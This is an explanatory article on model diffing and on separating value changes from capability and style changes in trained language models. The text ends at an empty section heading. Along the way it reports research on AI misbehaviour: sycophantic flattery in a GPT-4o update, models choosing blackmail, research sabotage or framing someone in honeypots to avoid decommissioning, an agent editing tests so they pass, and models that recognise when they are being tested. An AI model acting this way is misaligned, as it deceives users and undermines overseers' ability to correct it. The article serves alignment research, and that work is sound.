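# Telling value changes apart from capability and style changes in model diffs

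## What a model diff shows

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two versions of an AI model, usually from before and after a round of training. The result, a model diff, is a list of internal differences. In most published work, it is a ranked list of "features", the units into which researchers break down a model's internal state. The name comes from software engineering, where programmers review a new version of a program by reading only the lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018. The hope was that reviewers could check a new model's safety by looking at what had changed since the last one deployed.

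Most differences listed in a model diff concern formatting, knowledge, skills or chat conventions. A few may concern the model's goals or preferences, and a safety reviewer wants to find these.

### Post-training and checkpoints

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. This pre-training produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI post-trains ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of good responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In that second stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and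 whether users like it.

A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training. A diff can compare any two checkpoints, such as a base model and the chat model made from it, or the current chat model and its intended replacement. The second comparison is the one that matters before a release, and a single release can combine many changes. OpenAI, for example, tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. By May 2025, it had released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year.

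Post-training uses far less computation than pre-training, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues expect its effects to be limited in scope. They think the change may be easier to understand than the whole model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

### Activations and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of typically several thousand numbers that encodes what the model has computed about the text up to that point. A single number on the list is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts.

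Directions work better. If the activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the assumption as a sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\phi_i$ the direction for concept $i$, and $\alpha_i$ the strength with which that concept is present. Such a direction is a feature (some papers say "latent"). The survey's definition asks for two things: the feature's activity has to predict the presence of the concept, and it has to be causally relevant to it. Barez and colleagues regard the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

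Nobody hands researchers the directions. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation $h$ into strengths $f_i \geq 0$, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the directions $d_i$ in the dictionary:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

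Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make this loss small, on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, so training favors reconstructing each activation from few features. Researchers usually fix the length of every $d_i$ at one. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions long, without using fewer features.

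Later variants drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. That is 32 times as many features as the activation has numbers, with a limit of 64 active features per activation.

### One dictionary, two checkpoints

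The simplest way to diff two checkpoints is to apply one dictionary to both and see which features became more active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, used this method to explain emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, GPT-4o also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

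They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of its pre-training data. They then ran the model before and after fine-tuning on the same 44 prompts and computed, for each feature, the change in its average activation:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ before}} .$$

A feature whose average goes from 0.2 to 1.1 has $\Delta_i = 0.9$ and ranks above one that goes from 3.0 to 3.4. Wang and colleagues sorted the features by $\Delta_i$, kept the top 1,000, and tested each for its effect on behaviour, which left ten. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they labelled "toxic persona", ranked tenth in the original sort, so nine features had risen more but affected misalignment less.

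A dictionary made from the earlier model describes the later model in the earlier model's terms. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this shows how the fine-tuned model uses existing abstractions in new contexts. The dictionary is less suited to a concept that fine-tuning introduced, because it may have no entry for that concept.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed another method in October 2024. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models at once. Both models, A and B, process the same text. The encoder takes the two activations together and produces a single set of strengths $f_i$, and the decoder then rebuilds each activation with directions that belong to that model alone:

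$$\hat h^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A , \qquad \hat h^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B .$$

The loss adds up the two errors and charges for the length of both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^A - \hat h^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right) .$$

The directions can vary in length here, and their lengths show how the models differ. If both models represent a concept, both reconstructions need a direction of substantial length for it. If only B does, the direction $d_i^A$ doesn't reduce the error on A, but the last term still penalizes its length, so training shrinks it towards zero.

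To compare the two lengths, researchers use the relative norm, which Minder and colleagues write (with A as the base model and B as the chat model) as

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(i) = \frac{1}{2} \left( 1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert - \lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\max \left( \lVert d_i^B \rVert , \lVert d_i^A \rVert \right)} \right) .$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Minder and colleagues count a feature as exclusive to A below 0.1, as shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and as exclusive to B above 0.9. The table gives worked examples of three invented features in two dimensions.

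| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B | Relative norm | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.80), length 1.00 | (0.66, 0.88), length 1.10 | ½ (1 + 0.10/1.10) ≈ 0.55 | shared |
| 2 | (0.03, 0.04), length 0.05 | (0.80, −0.60), length 1.00 | ½ (1 + 0.95/1.00) ≈ 0.98 | exclusive to B |
| 3 | (0.30, 0.40), length 0.50 | (0.60, 0.80), length 1.00 | ½ (1 + 0.50/1.00) = 0.75 | stronger in B, in neither band |

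In their first trial, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The researchers couldn't immediately make sense of most of the exclusive features. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions were weakly or even negatively correlated. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in those cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. That would be a real change, but the relative norm misses it because it measures only length.

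That was a preliminary note, and researchers now read crosscoder results more cautiously. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, notes that the comparison depends on the crosscoder's training objective as well as on the models, and Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty on lengths can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat model-exclusive features as hypotheses that need further validation. Their definition of model diffing includes differences in how two models use shared features, as well as the search for new ones. In addition to the two methods above, they describe sparse autoencoders trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations.

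### Labels, steering and ablation

Either method produces a numbered direction and a score, and someone must then work out what the direction stands for and write a short description, called the feature's label. Researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a language model to summarise what they have in common. The feature's effect on output provides further evidence. Multiplying its direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words gives a score for every token, and the feature promotes the highest-scoring tokens. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly on sentences about business competition but promoted words about war. It takes both kinds of evidence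 to suggest that the feature brings in the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The paper also reports a test of labels in which a language model had to pick which of three texts came from amplifying the labelled feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one set of features in Google's Gemma 2 2B, labels from activating passages led to the right text 49% of the time and labels from promoted tokens 57%. Neither figure is high, so a label is best treated as a summary of some evidence about a feature.

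Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs, and observing how its behaviour changes. The activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with a negative $\alpha$ for subtraction. When Wang and colleagues added the "toxic persona" direction to the original GPT-4o, it gave malicious answers. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Steering too strongly makes any model's output incoherent, so they tuned the strength for each feature to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. Barez and colleagues accept such results as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of the mechanism, because the added vector may affect several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route the model does not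 normally use.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution while the model runs. In the simplest version, an activation $h$ in which feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ becomes $h - f_i d_i$. Steering can show that more of a feature is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the feature at all, so a feature can pass one test and fail the other. If the concept still appears in the model's responses after ablation, Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can express it through other, redundant features.

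### Size of change and kind of change

A diff ranks features by how much they changed. Neither $\Delta_i$ nor the relative norm shows what a feature is for. A feature for numbered lists, a feature for telling users what they want to hear, and a feature for a newly learned fact can all have the same score.

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They compared each with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out features that had changed only because of the subject. They then sorted the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most by hand, using their labels. Although these models had plainly changed for the worse, most of the features concerned conversation structure, particular tokens or prompt format. A minority concerned jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions),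 sarcasm and manipulation, which had all risen, or refusal and empathy, which had fallen. They tested about 30 candidate features per model by steering, and a fifth of these could induce misalignment. Among the candidates, a feature's rank by size of change did not correlate with its effect when steered. All the candidates came from the top of the list, the part people actually read, so this is little evidence about features that barely changed.

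Ordinary chat training also produces many new features. In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turn from the model's. These tokens appear to carry some of the chat model's behaviour, so it would be rash to dismiss the features as formatting. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, they recovered about as much of the chat model's behaviour as when they added the more chat-specific half of the exclusive features.

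Much of the practical interest in sorting such lists comes from one episode. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later tentatively blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, it thought, these changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

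OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. A model diff is appealing here because it does not require anyone to have thought of the problem in advance. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, open by asking whether interpretability could have caught the update, and answer "Maybe with model diffing!" Their experiments compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, so they do not show whether diffing would have caught the problem in GPT-4o.

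A diff of that update might well have included a feature for flattery or for agreeing with the user. But the update also changed how the model handled memory and brought in fresher data, and any features those changes moved would have appeared in the same list, ordered by size. OpenAI's expert testers had a similar difficulty when judging the model's behaviour. Some felt that the model was slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

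## What would count as a change in values

A reviewer needs some account of what a value is before looking for value changes in a model diff, because the size of a change to a feature does not show what the feature is for. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires, and people who evaluate AI systems distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. Reviewers can use both distinctions to sort changed features. Some features are hard to classify this way, and there is a serious objection that this way of sorting does not fit neural networks at all.

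### Beliefs and desires

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. Suppose both include butter, but the man actually bought margarine. The detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list, but the man's mistake was buying the wrong thing, and changing his list would not fix that.

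Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a reasonable person revises it when the evidence goes against it. A desire works the other way round. Someone who wants the door shut and sees that it is open can still want it shut and get up to close it. A belief and a desire can have the same content, "the door is shut", so the content alone does not show whether a person believes it or wants it.

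A feature labelled "honesty" because it is active on passages about honesty may only register that honesty is the subject. A model needs such a feature to summarise an essay on lying or to write a convincing liar, and it can represent honesty in great detail without acting on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, when they trained models on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave. A model might learn to recite the constitution without otherwise changing, so they tested their experimental models on factual recall of the text, open-ended questions about values, and a fictional scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. Models that recalled more also did better on the other two tests, and the researchers concluded that the models had somewhat internalised the content. However,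 the models had seen different amounts of training text, so recall and conduct could have improved together without one depending on the other.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a desire. On a functional account, a desire is whatever internal state combines with a belief about which action would bring something about, and so leads to that action. On a dispositional account, a desire is a disposition to act in certain ways across a range of circumstances, and no single internal state has to correspond to it. If the functional account is right, a model diff is a natural place to look for values. If the dispositional account is right, a diff can reveal at most the causes of a changed disposition, and the evidence that the disposition changed has to come from behaviour.

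### Four kinds of change

AI evaluators separate capability from propensity. To measure capability, they try to elicit a model's best performance. To measure propensity, they leave several actions open to the model and record which one it takes. A model may be able to write a convincing phishing email but decline to, or it may try to give a safe drug dose but get the figure wrong.

Propensity is still a mixture, because what a model tends to do depends on both its aims and its beliefs about its situation. Separating aims from beliefs, and both from capability and style, gives four kinds of feature. A value feature changes which outcome the model chooses when its options, knowledge and skill stay fixed. A capability feature changes whether the model reaches the outcome it has chosen. General knowledge, such as which drugs interact, counts as capability. A style feature changes how the model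 expresses its choice. A situation-belief feature changes what the model believes about the case at hand, such as who is asking, whether the emails are real, or whether anyone will use the result.

The standard formula for rational choice shows where each kind enters. An agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected worth,

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a, s)\, U(o) ,$$

where $P(o \mid a, s)$ is the probability that the action leads to outcome $o$ in the situation $s$, as the agent understands it, and $U(o)$ is what that outcome is worth to the agent. Capability and situation beliefs affect $P$. Values are in $U$. Style appears nowhere in the sum.

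Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test and can either repair the program or edit the test so that it passes. A working program is worth 1, and a repair succeeds with probability $p$, which the agent estimates correctly. An edited test is worth $w$ if the task is a practice exercise and nothing if people rely on the program. The agent believes the task is an exercise with probability $r$. The expected value of repairing is then $p$, and the expected value of editing is $r \times w$.

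| Version of the agent | p | r | w | Worth of repairing | Worth of editing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | edits |
| After a capability change | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | repairs |
| After a change in situation belief | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | repairs |
| After a value change | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | repairs |
| After a style change | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | edits, reports it in other words |

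Three different changes can each turn an agent that edits tests into one that repairs programs, and counting edited tests before and after training would show the same improvement for all three. To isolate the value change, a tester has to hold the other quantities constant. Suppose the tester gives each version a bug that it repairs six times in ten, and makes clear that the program is an exercise. Repairing is then worth 0.6 to every version. Editing the tests is worth 0.4 to the version whose values changed and 1.0 to the others, so only the version whose values changed still repairs the program.

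A language model might not compute anything like this sum, and the formula serves here only to keep the four kinds apart. Because $r$ and $w$ affect the choice only through their product, a tester cannot separate them by watching the agent choose unless the tester controls what the agent believes. Telling a model that a program is an exercise works only if the model believes it, and a model may hold beliefs about its situation that it never states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found such beliefs when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

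### Criteria and where they fail

The definition of a value change describes an ideal comparison. In practice, a reviewer has to rely on signs of such a change, and each sign is misleading in some cases.

Altering a feature can change what a model chooses because the feature carries a value or because it carries knowledge, so an effect on choice doesn't by itself show that values have changed. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes experiments with the Jacobian Lens, Anthropic's method for reading word-like concepts in Claude's activations. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer to a question about the number of legs went from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, continent, language and currency. These effects are strong and specific, but they have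 nothing to do with preference. Similarly, altering a feature that carries a mistaken belief about which medicine is safe would change the model's recommendation without changing its values. A test based on choices can also miss a real value if the options don't differ in the respect that the value concerns.

Breadth is a better sign that training changed something general. If a model has come to care more about honesty, the change should show up across topics such as tax advice and code review, both in chat and when the model acts alone. The clearest evidence on breadth comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in "honeypots", fictional scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In their three honeypots, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22%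 of the time on average.

The team first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios very close to those in the test, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had not taken the unethical option. This lowered the rate of unethical choices only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think about ethics, which led to more reasoning about why the unethical option was wrong, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and roughly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

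Separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour, did not show a matching reduction in misalignment, although the honeypot results alone look like a thorough change of values. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on synthetic honeypots, shows the same pattern. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on synthetic honeypots.

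A small dataset in which the model faced no temptation worked better. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave careful advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the honeypot scores as much as 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots, and the resulting model also did best on overall misaligned behaviour in the wider audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misalignment rate rose back to 19%.

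A feature that rose during the honeypot training and suppressed blackmail when steered could therefore be a feature for recognising a certain kind of trap. Tests on the honeypots alone would not distinguish this from a change in values. Such narrow results may be common. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Understanding generalisation is now one of the research priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team.

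The range of topics a change affects is an imperfect sign of whether values have changed. A habit of using headings shows up on every topic, and so does an improvement in reading comprehension, but neither is a change in values. Some values are also narrow. A preference for one company's products would show up in very few conversations, but a reviewer would certainly want to know about it.

Another criterion is that the change should still appear when two checkpoints are compared on tasks they do equally well. This rules out the capability change in the coding example. It requires a sound measure of skill, though, and a model can seem to have lost knowledge that it still has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of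 the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model looks less capable because it fails the questions, though it still has the facts. If training only added something that blocks the answer, the model hasn't acquired a scruple about hacking either. The criterion is also hard to apply when a value depends on a skill. The advice data seem to have worked by teaching ethical reasoning, which a model can do well or badly, so matching two checkpoints on that skill might cancel out the change under study.

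Finally, a value should not depend on a single prompt or persona. Kutasov's group ran the research-sabotage scenario with the AI under different names and found that Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the name was not Claude, though it still misbehaved often as Claude. Some of its good conduct therefore depended on the Claude persona. After training on the constitution, the models also answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from the same questions phrased as "what do you think". Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this difference.

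Requiring a value to appear under every persona would be too strict. Nearly all users meet the model as Claude, so a preference that only Claude shows still affects them. It makes more sense to report such a value along with the conditions under which it appears.

### Hard cases

Whether a model refuses a request depends on its values, its skill at noticing harm, and its beliefs about who is asking. After training, a model may refuse more questions about poisons because it gives more weight to possible harm, because it recognises disguised requests it used to miss, or because it now mistakes ordinary users for attackers. A tester can control for the second possibility by using requests that both checkpoints easily recognise as harmful, and for the third by giving both the same credible account of the user. Some changes in refusal are only changes in phrasing, such as when the model apologises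 instead of lecturing but withholds the same information.

Factual accuracy is mostly a matter of capability. The exception is when a model has the right answer but gives a wrong one. If a checkpoint answers a question correctly when nothing is at stake, but incorrectly when the truth would embarrass the company deploying it, the error is a failure of honesty rather than a lack of knowledge. An overall accuracy score cannot distinguish between these two kinds of error.

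Whether sycophancy reflects a change in values depends on why the model agrees. Suppose a user says that a flawed proof is correct, and the model now approves it, though it would have found the error if the user had offered no opinion. The model may be putting the user's approval above the truth, which would be a change in values. It may instead be treating the user's confidence as evidence, as a person might with a colleague who knows the field, which would be a change in its beliefs about the situation. If it still points out the error, but only after two sentences of praise, the flattery is a matter of style. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed much more than style, and the odd tone that some testers noticed may have been a sign of a change in what the model would endorse.

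A change in warmth is a change in style if the model's verdict stays the same. For example, a model can say kindly that a business plan will lose money. If the warmer model omits the criticism, so that the person never learns about the loss, its choice of outcome has changed, which counts as a change in values. A feature labeled "encouragement" could produce either change, perhaps at different strengths, so the label isn't enough to tell them apart.

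An adopted persona is harder still to classify, because a model can portray values without otherwise having them. A model that writes better villains after training has gained a skill. If the villain's attitudes also appear in answers to ordinary questions, as the "toxic persona" did in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues studied, the change meets the criterion of breadth and counts as a value change for practical purposes. The blackmail scenarios are an intermediate case. In one that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model's primary goal is to serve American interests. Responses that resort to blackmail typically argue that the stakes justify the threat, because decommissioning would end the model's ability to pursue this goal. After training on the advice data, a model still accepted the goal but rejected blackmail as a means. Training had changed what the model was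 willing to do for an assigned goal, which a reviewer who looked only for changes in the goal would miss.

### The objection that values and skills do not separate

This sorting assumes that beliefs and desires are separate states. The philosopher Ruth Millikan described representations for which that distinction breaks down. A bee's dance tells other bees where nectar is and directs them there. On Millikan's view, a bee that follows the dance acquires one inner representation that both pictures the location and guides the flight, rather than working out a route from a belief about nectar and a desire for it. She called such states "pushmi-pullyu representations", after a two-headed animal in a children's book.

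Language models may have many states that are not clearly either beliefs or preferences. Pre-training teaches a model to expect certain continuations of a text, and when the model generates text, those expectations produce the next word. If it is writing as an AI character that it expects to turn to blackmail, it will blackmail. Kutasov's group prefers an explanation of this kind for their results. They suspect that Claude treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what pre-training led it to expect of an AI in such a story. To test this, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that behave well, none of it specifically about blackmail, before the usual chat fine-tuning. Misalignment on the honeypots fell significantly. Training on a larger set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail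 rate from 65% to 19%. Because the model acts by continuing text, there may be no answer to whether the stories changed a belief about how AI characters behave or a preference about how to behave.

A model needs to represent manipulation to manipulate people, to warn them about it and to refuse to do it, so a feature for manipulation could grow stronger with any of these behaviours. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with those in their base versions and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pre-training. If a trained behaviour draws on old, general-purpose parts, there may be no component that a reviewer could identify as the new value.

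On a broader version of the objection, models have no values to locate, only tendencies tied to contexts. Much evidence supports this. Claude behaves worse under another name. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, and this training did not carry over well to tasks where the model acted through tools. Anthropic later added tool definitions and more varied instructions to that training without changing the users' requests. The tools were useless for those requests, yet performance on the honeypots improved faster. A firmly held value would be unlikely to depend on whether the prompt lists unused tools.

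The definitions avoid part of this objection because they sort changes by their effects, which doesn't require the network to keep values and skills in separate places. In the coding example, a single circuit could supply both the probabilities and the worths, and training could still change one much more than the other. Some features might have both kinds of effect, such as shifting choices on matched tasks while also improving accuracy, and a reviewer should then record both.

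Researchers can also measure how separable values and capability are. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while preserving general capability. Their best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures and left capability largely intact. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to multi-turn audits and to models up to 4.7 times larger. If deceiving people and solving problems depended on entirely the same mechanisms, reducing one should have damaged the other. However, these results concern the behaviour of whole models and leave open whether any single feature is as separable.

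The advice data are the best counterexample to the view that there are only contexts. Conversations about a user's dilemma have little in common with a scenario in which the model itself reads emails and decides what to send, but training on the first still carried over to the second. A more pointed result comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), who trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec (a developer's description of how its model should behave) before fine-tuning them. Two models that then went through identical alignment fine-tuning could generalise to different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. Since both models were trained on the same demonstrations of behaviour, a list of the situations in which each had learned what to do would not predict the difference.

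The objection does succeed against the idea of a pure value feature, one that changes choices and nothing else. Reviewers probably won't find any. They can still judge, as a matter of degree, what a feature mainly affects and in which contexts. An effect that appears only in some contexts can still be called a value, since people who are scrupulous at work and careless at home have values too, and their friends learn which ones apply where.

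### Expressed values as an outside standard

If it is rarely clear from a feature alone whether it reflects values, capability or style, an independent measure of a model's values would help reviewers check their labels. Anthropic has built the largest candidate so far. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began this work in *Values in the Wild* by extracting values from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They defined values as normative considerations that a response states or demonstrates, and found 3,307.

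Because 3,307 separate values are too many for a practical comparison of models, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) first grouped those with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. It then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, with roughly 5,000 for each pairing of three models and twenty languages. According to The Decoder, the sample came from two weeks in May 2026. A Claude-based tool marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical procedure then controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed, and condensed values that tend to occur together into a few axes.

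This produced four axes: deference to the user versus caution about risks, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour about uncertainty versus polished execution. Anthropic expressed each model's average position in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth (0.17), deference (0.14) and brevity (0.14). Opus 4.6 leaned towards rigour (0.10), deference (0.09) and brevity (0.08), and Opus 4.7 towards caution (0.24) and depth (0.23). These profiles agree with what users and Anthropic's staff had already said about the models, for example that Opus 4.7 hedges more.

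The differences are real but small. On the axis from deference to caution, where Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are furthest apart, the gap is 0.38 standard deviations. If each model's positions follow a bell curve with about the same spread, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. The four axes together account for only 15% of the variation in expressed values.

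The axes have some clear merits as a standard for labelling features. They come from ordinary use, don't depend on sparse autoencoders or crosscoders, and can reveal shifts that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic suggests profiling models on these axes before and after release to flag unexpected changes. A sharp shift towards deference and warmth in GPT-4o's profile would have been a useful warning in April 2025.

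But an expressed value is not the same thing as a value in the sense of the four-way sorting. The 339 include brevity, order and compliance, and the axis from depth to brevity would count largely as style. The statistical controls apply to what the user brought to the conversation, not to the model's knowledge and skill, so Opus 4.7 might acknowledge its limitations more often because it cares more about candour or because it is better at noticing them. Differences between languages raise the same doubt. Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian, and Anthropic does not yet know whether this reflects the training data, conversational customs or both. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of its quality. A reviewer would need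 to know whether Claude's judgement of the plan differed, and a count of expressed values does not show that.

Honeypots and similar tests come closer to measuring choice because the model has to do one thing or another, but it may not believe the scenario. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a blackmail scenario as invented, and that when researchers disabled the internal signs of this recognition, it attempted blackmail in some runs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* therefore treats all such tests as proxies. In one study, OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect from a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing them.

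An outside standard for features would have to combine the two kinds of measurement. Suppose a feature labelled "encouragement" has risen between two checkpoints. The newer model's conversations should then be warmer. If they aren't, the label is probably wrong or the feature has little effect. If they are, the reviewer still has to give both checkpoints the same flawed business plan, confirm that both can find the flaw, and see which of them tells the user.

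## Whether a feature changed at all: errors of the measuring tools

A model diff can list a feature as new even though the older model already had the same concept. If such a feature is labeled "refusing harmful requests", a reviewer might report that training gave the model a new value, when the diffing method had only described an old concept awkwardly. Researchers have found several errors of this kind since the first crosscoder trials, and in one well-studied case they affected most of the features that looked new.

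### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

The crosscoder's loss includes an L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on the length of every active feature's direction in each model (A is the base model and B is the chat model). The penalty is proportional to the size of a feature's contribution, even when that contribution is tiny. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model.

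One is complete shrinkage. Take a concept that has strength 1 in the chat model on some token and a lower strength $s$ in the base model. Let $x$ be what the feature contributes to the reconstruction of the base model, $f_i \lVert d_i^A \rVert$. The part of the loss that depends on $x$ is

$$(s - x)^2 + \lambda x ,$$

which is smallest at $x = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the feature contributes 0.7 to the chat model. If $s$ is 0.25, it contributes nothing to the base model, so its direction there shrinks to length zero. The relative norm is then 1, the reading for a feature found only in the chat model. Yet the base model has the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength, and the crosscoder has left it in the reconstruction error.

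In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with a different feature from the one it uses for the chat model. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$. A single shared feature has a sparsity penalty of $\lambda\alpha(\lVert d \rVert + \lVert d \rVert)$. The crosscoder could instead learn two features, one with direction $d$ in the base model and zero in the chat model, and the other with zero in the base model and $d$ in the chat model. Their combined penalty is $\lambda\alpha(\lVert d \rVert + 0) + \lambda\alpha(0 + \lVert d \rVert)$, which is the same, and they reconstruct both models equally well, so the loss is no lower for the shared feature. The diff then shows one concept that the base model lost and another that the chat model gained, even though both models have the same concept.

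### Latent Scaling

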